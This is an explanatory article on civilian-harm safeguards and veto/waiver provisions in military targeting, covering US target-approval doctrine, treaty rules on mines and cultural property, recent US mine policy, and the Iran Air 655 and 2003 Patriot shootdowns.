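# Civilian-harm safeguards and override provisions in automated targeting systems

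## How a target is approved and where the safeguards sit

An automated targeting system is software or a weapon that does part of the work of finding, selecting or attacking a target. Some of these systems only sort intelligence for human analysts, while others fire without further human instruction. Armed forces rely on four main safeguards against mistakes that would kill civilians: information about a target must be recent, people must control the decision, civilians should be warned before the attack, and only certain commanders may set aside one of these checks. States wrote early versions of such rules into a 1907 treaty on sea mines and were still negotiating over autonomous drones in 2026.

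### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. The United States classifies its own targeting software this way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine US commanders follow when choosing and striking targets, says that automation speeds up the analyst's work and cautions against relying on it for expertise.

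A defensive weapon with an automatic mode is typically a gun or missile battery that protects a ship or base from incoming missiles. An operator switches the mode on because people react too slowly. The weapon then detects, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and course match those of a threat, and the operator can only intervene by stopping it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses much the same definition. Taken literally, the wording in ICRC (2026) also covers a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode. That gun fires only at objects in the air near one ship, and a crew watches it. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening such limits on where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack. According to ICRC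 (2021), the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists autonomous weapons and decision support as separate military uses of AI, but the same type of software can serve in either, according to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. The distinction matters for the safeguards because only a decision-support system produces a named target that somebody can check before the attack. With a weapon that picks its own targets, people have to limit in advance what it may fire at and where.

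### From nomination to launch

Two US documents describe what happens before an attack on a fixed target, such as a walled compound with a building that analysts believe to be a missile store. They are the 2018 doctrine and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page instruction on building and maintaining the file on a target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to the instruction's bold-type warning that careless work at this stage can do the United States and its allies strategic harm. Later editions may differ in detail.

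The compound is first entered as a target record in the Modernized Integrated Database, which was then the US military's central store of target intelligence. The record lists the compound's identity number, name, coordinates and function code, and the dates the record was first produced and last updated. Any command, service or agency may nominate the compound as a target. Reviewers check that the file is complete and, if it is, add the compound to a list of candidate targets.

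Intelligence agencies then vet the target by judging whether the site has the function listed in its record. The standard panel is the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They normally have ten working days, or 48 hours if a command asks them to expedite, and a session should cover about twenty targets. Each agency concurs, concurs with comments, disagrees or abstains. An agency with no intelligence of its own on the site is supposed to abstain, so a panel of four may give only one or two opinions.

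It is unclear how much weight vetting carries. The 2016 standards allow commanders to forgo it, though the instruction strongly advises against doing so. The 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff makes vetting optional and says it should not become universal, because the agencies have limited capacity and should spend it on targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a commander has to suspect that a record is wrong before asking for the check, and an outdated record that looks complete and certain gives little reason for suspicion.

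During the next stage, validation, a legal adviser makes a recommendation on whether the compound is a lawful target and what restrictions should apply. The joint force commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, then decides. The compound goes onto the joint target list if nothing restricts an attack, or onto a restricted list that records the restriction, the reason for it and who may lift it. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on the no-strike list, which is not a target list.

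Staff then match a weapon to the building and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm. A separate instruction covers the casualty formula behind the estimate. Staff must identify the function, distance and direction of any civilian site within a set radius. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The doctrine prohibits basing the decision on the numerical estimate alone.

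The compound now competes with other nominations for a place on a prioritised list, which the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if much time has passed since validation. Once the commander approves the list, units receive their orders and plan the mission. Before launch, they confirm that the target still matters and that its location is correct, and they may still change or cancel the attack.

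US doctrine places positive identification, the recognition of a target from direct observation or sensor data, in the execution phase. But Italy entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), stating that identification is always required in that phase only for dynamic targeting, the fast procedure for targets that turn up during operations. On that view, a planned strike on a fixed compound could rely entirely on earlier identification.

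The table places the four safeguards along this path.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Current-data requirement | Vetting and upkeep of the target lists | The age of the intelligence behind the target record |
| Human control | Vetting, validation, the commander's approval, the last check before launch | The target folder, which software fills largely from the database; at the end, live sensor data if there is any |
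| Warning | Between approval and launch | Beliefs about who is at or near the site; the military need for surprise |
| Limits on who may set a check aside | Target lists, collateral damage estimate, approval | The no-strike list, the estimate, and the restrictions on file |

The other checks depend on the current-data requirement. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each joint force sets its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind a listed target. When a target passes the limit, staff must notify the officer responsible for validation, and the target comes off the list. Before it can return, analysts must check that the record is still true (re-vetting), and the target must be validated again. Before the limit is reached, a target is re-vetted only if analysts have observed a significant change in the site's function, so a change that nobody notices does not lead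 to a new check.

Under the same instruction, analysts revalidate the annotated images of a target every five years in ordinary planning, although a building can become a school in much less time. Commands review the target lists of existing war plans at least every three years. In a crisis, they must revalidate all relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin.

### Veto and waiver

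People use "override" to mean either a veto, which stops an attack that the system or plan would carry out, or a waiver, which lets an attack go ahead although a safeguard is unmet. Only the veto adds a safeguard, so an assurance that "a human can override the system" is worth little until one knows which act it covers.

The officer responsible for validation can refuse the compound as a target, the commander can strike it from the list, and the people carrying out the mission can call off the attack. Some other checks are only advisory. The commander keeps full authority to attack the compound even if all four agencies disagree with its description, and the legal adviser only makes a recommendation.

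The same documents also contain waivers. A commander may skip vetting, and the headquarters that imposed a restriction may lift it. The Secretary of Defense or the President may approve a strike whose expected harm is beyond a theatre commander's authority. The 2018 doctrine also opens with a general waiver, which lets commanders depart from it if they judge that exceptional circumstances call for doing so.

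No commander can waive the law, so whether a senior officer can grant an exception for a site on the no-strike list depends on why the site is there. Germany insisted in a reservation to the NATO doctrine that some sites are listed for policy reasons, so attacking one does not always break the law. A senior officer can grant an exception for such a site. A working hospital is listed because the law protects it. It can lose that protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but someone has to establish that this has happened, and a senior officer's permission cannot replace that evidence. US doctrine in any case requires a site to be removed from the list before anyone authorises a strike on it.

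There is a good argument for making vetoes easy and waivers hard. A mistaken veto on the compound delays the strike by a day or two, since the building will still be there, but a mistaken waiver may kill the people inside. The argument is weaker for a ship under missile attack, where an operator who wrongly stops the defensive gun can lose the ship.

### The legal duties

The legal basis for these procedures is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. IIHL (2021), a roundtable paper of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, divides the article into seven duties. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods. They must choose the target that endangers civilians least when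 several offer a similar advantage. They must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain, and they must abort if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. They must also give effective advance warning "unless circumstances do not permit".

These duties differ in strength. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes that some depend on what is feasible, while the duty to warn has its own exception. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The exception for warnings is a waiver within the treaty itself, and the United States interprets it in the 2018 doctrine to mean that no warning is necessary when an attack depends on surprise.

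The duty to cancel has no such exception, but it begins only when the mistake "becomes apparent", which will not happen if nobody looks at the compound again. Most of the protection for a fixed target therefore has to come from the duty to verify.

Article 57 sets no maximum age for intelligence, but Bo (2026) argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that the duty of precaution still covers old data. She points out that decision-support platforms can flag how recent their data is and prompt a further check, so planners who fail to configure them properly breach that duty. This seems right where the flag exists and planners have time to act on it, but it leaves open how old is too old. Bo adds that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though gross negligence can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness.

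The article also does not mention a human operator. Lawyers and governments disagree over whether a machine could lawfully do the verification, which is one reason human control remains partly a matter of policy.

The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, which numbered 169 by April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among those that have not joined. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from general practice accepted as law. The ICRC explains in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in customary law as well as in the Protocol, and that the customary rules apply both in wars between states and in civil wars. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches the law of war, cites Rule 15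 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the general duty of precaution.

Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on customary international law, in assessing the war between them, for the duties to verify the target and to cancel or suspend the attack. US doctrine also contains both duties, along with a duty to warn. Disputes with a non-party are therefore mostly about what was feasible and what the circumstances allowed, and seldom about whether the duty exists.

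### When one error defeats every check

Four safeguards would be ample protection if they failed independently. In an invented example, a civilian site enters the process by mistake, and each of four checks misses such an error one time in ten. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that all four checks fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 5% of these cases a single false record defeats all four checks, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Those 5% all get through. The other 95% still face four independent checks, so the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5.01%. Out of 10,000 mistaken targets, roughly 501 get through instead of one.

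Adding a fifth check that relies on the same record only reduces the number of errors that get through from 501 to 500. A fifth check with its own source of information, such as a drone camera over the compound on the day, reduces it to about 50, because it catches nine in ten errors, including those caused by a false record. Better records also help. If false records account for 1% of cases instead of 5%, about 101 errors get through the original four checks.

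The 5% figure is probably too optimistic, because a civilian site seldom becomes a target by chance. If analysts have nominated a school as a barracks, the most likely reason is that a record describes it as one, in which case the shared fault is present from the start.

The US arrangement of 2018 shows how different safeguards come to rely on the same information. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one national database held all the target lists, all the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. It replicated continuously across hundreds of nodes, so an analyst in Washington and a planner in the theatre would have seen copies of the same entry. Reports on the US strike at Minab in Iran in February 2026 suggest that a school was still listed as a barracks. With such an entry, the legal adviser would see a military building, the estimate of civilian harm would leave out the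 pupils, the no-strike list would probably lack the site, and nobody would think of warning a school.

Haste can also be a common cause. A crisis shortens vetting and requires every relevant image to be revalidated quickly. The 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also assume, for planning purposes, that routine defence intelligence production may stop or slow during a crisis. The analysts who keep the underlying records could then fall behind just when commanders need those records checked.

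## Mines and protected sites: the first written safeguards and exceptions, 1907–1999

The US procedure for a fixed target lets people review the target several times before launch, but once a mine is armed, nobody can review its target or veto the attack. It explodes under whatever ship, vehicle or person sets it off, which may be a warship the next morning or a fishing boat three years later. Any safeguard has to be in place beforehand, through the mine's construction, the choice of where to lay it, or a warning to people who might come across it.

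### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

In 1907, governments at The Hague agreed to restrict automatic contact mines because, according to the preamble to Hague Convention VIII, a ban was not possible at the time. The convention requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings.

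The one-hour limit is a crude version of the current-data requirement. A minelayer knows roughly which ships are nearby, but that knowledge goes out of date as the mine drifts. In a two-knot current the mine travels about 3.7 kilometres in an hour, so the danger stays fairly close to the waters the minelayer could see. The limit ends the original decision without requiring a new check of the target. Its weakness is that the convention does not define "control", so a captain who stays near the mines could argue that the hour has not yet begun.

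Anchored mines that stay on their moorings have no fixed time limit. States at war must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must notify ship owners and governments of the danger zone, but a broad waiver lets them wait until "military exigencies permit". A notice would also reveal the mines' location to the enemy, so states have a military reason to withhold it while the minefield is useful, which is as long as it is dangerous. Neutral states that mine their own coasts have no such exception and must give notice in advance.

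The convention has other gaps. It forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a government can avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible, but had no deadline. The rules apply only if every state fighting in the war has joined the convention, and according to a legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have not strictly applied in any war since. The rules also effectively exclude modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The study still concludes that the convention has shaped the customary law on sea mines, which is probably its main value.

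### Mines with a time limit

On land, aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over ground that the force using them does not hold and cannot fence. The U.S. Senate found serious deficiencies in the original mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its resolution approving the convention recorded the President's intention to seek self-destruct devices on all remotely delivered mines. States adopted a version of this in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. The United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties and shows that the amended protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998.

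Every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a back-up self-deactivation feature, which leaves it inert once an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. Makers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10% of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

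For 1,000 activated mines, the permitted failures are:

- after 30 days, 1,000 × 0.10 = at most 100 mines that have not destroyed themselves;
- after 120 days, 1,000 × 0.001 = at most 1 mine that still works.

If the permitted maximum of 100 in 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them, a failure rate of no more than 1% (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Pairing the two mechanisms makes sense because self-destruction depends on a device working on time, while self-deactivation only requires a part to run out. A flat battery may stop the self-destruct timer, but it also disables the mine if the fuse needs the same battery.

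The limits still leave considerable danger. All 1,000 mines may be live for most of the first month, and up to 100 may stay live for most of the three months after that. Up to 99 inert mines may then remain, still full of explosive, and a farmer cannot tell them from the live one. The figures are also averages. If a single aircraft drops a production batch with a common defect, people living in the area could face far more than one live mine in a thousand.

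The rule is weaker for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and have no day limits. For any remote delivery that may affect civilians, the force must record the area, the number and type of mines, and their self-destruction times. It must also give effective advance warning "unless circumstances do not permit", the same exception as in Article 57.

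Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand can either use mines that meet the same limits or put long-lived mines inside a marked and fenced area, which troops must monitor and clear before leaving. The duty to monitor and clear lapses if enemy action forces them out of the area and makes compliance impossible. The drafters probably could not have required more of a retreating army, but long-lived mines, unlike mines with working timers, depend on troops holding the ground to supervise them. They lose that supervision just when the front is moving and civilians are likely to be on the roads.

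The protocol also let a state defer the self-destruction and self-deactivation limits for older mines for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. The end date was at least an improvement on the 1907 rules. The state had to use these mines as little as feasible, and remotely delivered ones had to meet at least one of the two requirements. With self-destruction alone, 100 of the 1,000 mines could stay live without self-deactivation as a back-up. Belarus invoked this waiver in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

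### Does self-deactivation work in the field?

When the United States loosened its mine policy in 2020, Good Morning America reported the Department of Defense's claim that a mine designed to become inactive after a set time has a 6-in-1-million chance of still being active after that time. At that rate, six out of a million mines would remain live, compared with the 1,000 that Amended Protocol II would allow after 120 days. The department also stated that it had no persistent mines, meaning mines without mechanisms to make them inactive, in its operational inventory.

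The claim may well be right about mines in good condition, but it is the user's own figure, and it is little evidence about mines that have spent decades in storage, hit hard ground or landed in mud. For a better test, clearance teams could count the live and inert mines in an area where the number laid is known. The records that Amended Protocol II requires would make such a count possible, but independent results are hard to find.

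Casualty totals do not show how often modern timers fail, because they include casualties from improvised mines and other unexploded munitions. They do show how much harm weapons cause when they stay live after the fighting. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual figure since 2020, and that at least 5,078 of them were civilians. These figures come from the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

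### Who may attack a protected site

A mine's safeguards depend on devices and notices. Treaties on cultural property dealt with who may set a safeguard aside when a person decides whether to attack.

The *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954), another Hague treaty, forbids attacks on monuments, museums and similar sites of great importance. For sites without special protection, the parties may waive this rule where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. The convention does not specify who can make that decision, so in principle a lieutenant could make it.

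A small number of sites on an international register have special protection, and the waiver for them is much narrower. It applies only in exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity, and only while the necessity lasts. The decision belongs to an officer commanding at least a division, typically 10,000 soldiers or more. An earlier draft, quoted in *The 1954 Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1999), left the decision to the staff of the large formation in charge. The final wording is better because it makes one identifiable person responsible.

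The 1999 Second Protocol, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2017), tightened the waiver for ordinary sites and created a new category of enhanced protection for heritage of the greatest importance to humanity. Its battalion rule added a restriction for ordinary sites, because the 1954 text required no particular rank to waive their protection. The earlier division rule applied only to specially protected sites.

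| Protection | Who decides | Ground for an attack | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1954 | No rank specified | Imperative military necessity | None required |
| Special, 1954 | Commander of a division or larger force | Exceptional and unavoidable military necessity | To the enemy, a reasonable time ahead, if circumstances permit; written reasons to an international commissioner as soon as possible |
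| Ordinary, 1999 | Commander of a battalion or larger force; a smaller one if circumstances do not permit otherwise | The site's function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Effective advance warning, if circumstances permit |
| Enhanced, 1999 | Highest operational level of command, except in immediate self-defence | The site's use has made it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use | Warning to the enemy and reasonable time to comply, except in immediate self-defence |

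If an enemy observer is directing artillery from the tower of a medieval church with ordinary protection, the 1954 text only requires an officer to judge that shelling the tower is imperatively necessary. Under the 1999 rules, the decision belongs to a battalion commander, who leads several hundred soldiers or more and must also consider whether smoke or a sniper would achieve much the same result. If a company is under fire and cannot reach the battalion, its captain may decide. That exception is reasonable, but it will tend to apply when people are most likely to be wrong.

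The three requirements protect the church in different ways. Requiring a high-ranking officer's approval slows requests and discourages casual ones, but it does not improve the information behind them. A division commander 20 kilometres away knows only what the units have reported about the tower, so if there is no observer, the general will make the same mistake as the captain. The 1999 ground is more useful because it requires evidence of the site's current use. The Second Protocol also applies Article 57's duties to verify targets and cancel attacks to cultural property.

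Giving notice of an attack provides a check that does not rely on the attacker's record. The defenders know who is in the tower, and they can withdraw the observer or dispute the claim. This check is easily lost because every version of the rule excuses attackers from giving notice when circumstances do not permit it, and attacks often depend on surprise.

### Mine policy in 2026

Current US policy on mines raises the same questions about who can authorize them, where they can be used and what warning must be given. The 2020 policy moved the authority to use anti-personnel mines from the Pentagon's civilian leaders to the combatant commanders, who each run US operations across a region, according to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021). President Biden reversed this in 2022 and barred the use of these mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025)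 cancelled the Biden policy and returned the authority to combatant commanders, without geographic limits.

The memo's interim policy lets senior commanders approve mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They must inform the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. These commanders outrank the 1954 division commander, but mission success is a much easier test to meet than unavoidable necessity. The technical safeguards are stricter than the treaty's. All mines, including hand-laid and anti-vehicle ones, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up. The department promises to keep checking the reliability of its stockpile, and repeats the treaty duty to warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit.

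The memo gave officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. It set no date for adopting one, and the interim policy stays in force until the Secretary signs a replacement. No replacement appears to have been published. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), sent on 3 April, still asked what the policy was. It also asked about images that seem to show US anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. Aircraft scatter mines of this type from the GATOR system, which is designed to deliver anti-personnel mines as well. The letter asked whether US forces had used the system, whether they had warned civilians before or after, and what precautions they take against mines that malfunction. The Landmine Monitor, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026),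 concludes only that US forces "may have used" the mines. Pictures of intact mines would not prove that the timers failed, since the mines are designed to remain in place until the timers run out.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, often called the Ottawa treaty, prohibits anti-personnel mines, with or without a timer, and no commander can grant an exception. The United States has not joined. By November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined, while Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had become the first countries to leave.

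In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not allow a state to withdraw while it is at war. Ukraine has continued to make and use antipersonnel mines.

With an absolute ban, nobody has to judge necessity under fire, but a government that decides it needs mines must leave the treaty or break it. Governments that leave can still be bound by Amended Protocol II, but it gives much weaker protection at the quantities now under discussion. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If an army laid that many outside fenced areas, the protocol's limit of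 one in a thousand would allow about 15,000 of them to be live after 120 days.

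## Automatic air defence and the operator's power to stop it, 1988–2005

An automatic air-defence weapon, unlike a mine, has an operator who can call off an attack, but the operator often has only a minute or so to do it. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 40 kilometres in that time.

In 1988 a US Navy cruiser equipped with the Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. No civilians died in the Patriot cases, so they are relevant to human control but not directly to civilian protection.

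### Consent and veto

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. In both, the radar detects and classifies an object. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. The choice of mode matters most when the operator is distracted or unsure, because if the operator does nothing, only automatic mode will fire.

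A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode's rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for people to approve each step. Hawley believes this experience made the Army complacent. He argued unsuccessfully for caution in 1992.

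Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles. It can be set to fire automatically at contacts that meet criteria entered in advance, or to leave the launch decision to the crew. The published version of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) omits the section on combat doctrine, so the cruiser's exact settings that day are unclear. But the firing sequence shows that human approval was required to fire. The captain turned a firing key, and the missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order before pressing a button to authorise the launch.

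| System and setting | What a person must do | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Authorise the launch | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Halt the engagement, if it is a mistake | The missile launches |
| Patriot, automatic, with launchers on standby | Order the launchers to "ready" | No launch; after the order, the system fires unless someone halts it |
| Aegis missiles on the cruiser, 3 July 1988 | Turn the key and authorise the launch | No launch |

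### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles (87 km), and about seven minutes later the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

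The mistake began with the codes that aircraft transponders send in reply to a radio query. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight, but the sailor responsible for identification also saw a military code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, and for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive signals from that distance instead of following the plane. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so Fogarty thought the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

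The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on one of the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers. Several checks then depended on the same bad reading. Radio operators addressed some of their warnings to an "Iranian F-14". The admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf agreed to an attack on an F-14, and he had no live data link to check the ship's reports.

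The crew might have caught the error with an airline timetable. Naval commanders had sent one to ships in the Gulf five days earlier, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the contact appeared. It listed flight 655 for 09:50, which made the plane 27 minutes late, though another list in the US Department of Defense investigation gives 09:59. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later mentioned the delay while explaining why the contact looked suspicious. But flight 655 was the first airliner due out of Bandar Abbas that day, and the next was not due until 12:40, so it seems that a crew that knew the first flight had not yet left should have been expecting it.

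Nor did the radio warnings establish who was in the plane. The two US ships involved issued nine in about five minutes:

- five on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally have the equipment to receive;
- four on the civilian distress frequency, the last of them from the frigate USS Sides.

Most of the warnings gave a course, speed and position, so pilots had to work out whether they were the "unknown aircraft". The Sides broadcast the airliner's transponder code, which its pilot could have recognised at once, but did so less than a minute before the captain of the Vincennes decided to fire. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers. In 1987 the United States had issued a general notice that aircraft in the Gulf should monitor that frequency. Controllers in the Bandar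 Abbas tower did not tell the pilot about the naval battle ahead of him.

Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight followed another US warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

The crew took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, but an airliner that has not heard a warning behaves the same way as an attacker ignoring it. Their experience probably encouraged the mistake. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet the area's air traffic centre at Oman handled about 1,775 commercial flights in a single week.

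The airliner's altitude was better evidence, since the airliner was climbing and an attacking plane might be expected to descend. The ship's computer tracked the climb correctly throughout. But the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small panel on a console or rely on what they heard over a crowded voice circuit. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that he may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected.

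The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the report without checking the console in front of him. Captain Will Rogers did not normally read his own console either. He practised "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless their commander stops them. This made sense while he was fighting the gunboats, but it left him dependent on his adviser for the facts he needed to intervene.

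Rogers used his authority to delay firing. He had told the admiral that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Instead, he ordered a fire-control radar aimed at the aircraft. This would have alerted a fighter pilot, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such radar. One officer stood up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the threat.

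Two crew members on the Sides, 18 nautical miles away, recalled identifying the contact as an airliner carrying pilgrims. The ship's captain judged it no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. The published timeline records no message relaying this to the Vincennes, although Rogers had just been given command of both ships.

The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single correction would have changed the decision, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked and Rogers had too little time to resolve every uncertainty. Rogers also had reason to fear waiting, because an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors.

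Crowe's argument is a fair defence of Rogers, but it also implies a serious weakness in the safeguard. If the correct identity code, altitude and air corridor would not have changed the decision, then human consent did little to protect any airliner on that course that failed to answer. Fogarty was more hopeful, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

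The first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had originally described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor. One altitude that the Vincennes reported afterwards, 7,800 feet, matched the tapes only at 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea.

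### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes acted on incorrect information even though the ship's computer had the correct data. In Kuwait, on the night of 22 March 2003, the first error came from the computer. A British Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A Patriot missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

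The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the classification criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. A descending jet with no working transponder could meet them. The board thought the Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The crew could use a procedure for returning with a failed transponder only if they knew it had failed.

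Simpler, unencrypted codes should have provided a second way to recognise the plane, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this isolation had made the codes harder to obtain. The isolation also left the operators without the wider air picture.

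The crew had about one minute to decide. The board believed that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

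It is unclear whether the crew had that minute to approve the launch or to stop it. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both losses of 2003. The distinction may not have mattered much here, because an operator who has learned to trust a classification, and has nothing to check it against, will probably approve a launch that needs consent and allow one that proceeds automatically.

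After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. Operators had previously been able to stop a launch, but now the system needed an order taking the launchers off standby before it could fire. That order did not sound like permission to fire.

In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare the launchers. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do, and the first available launcher fired at a US Navy F-18. The Register (2004) identified the pilot who was killed as Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier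 USS Kitty Hawk.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. The officer formally had a veto, but to use it he would have had to realise within seconds that his own order had started an attack.

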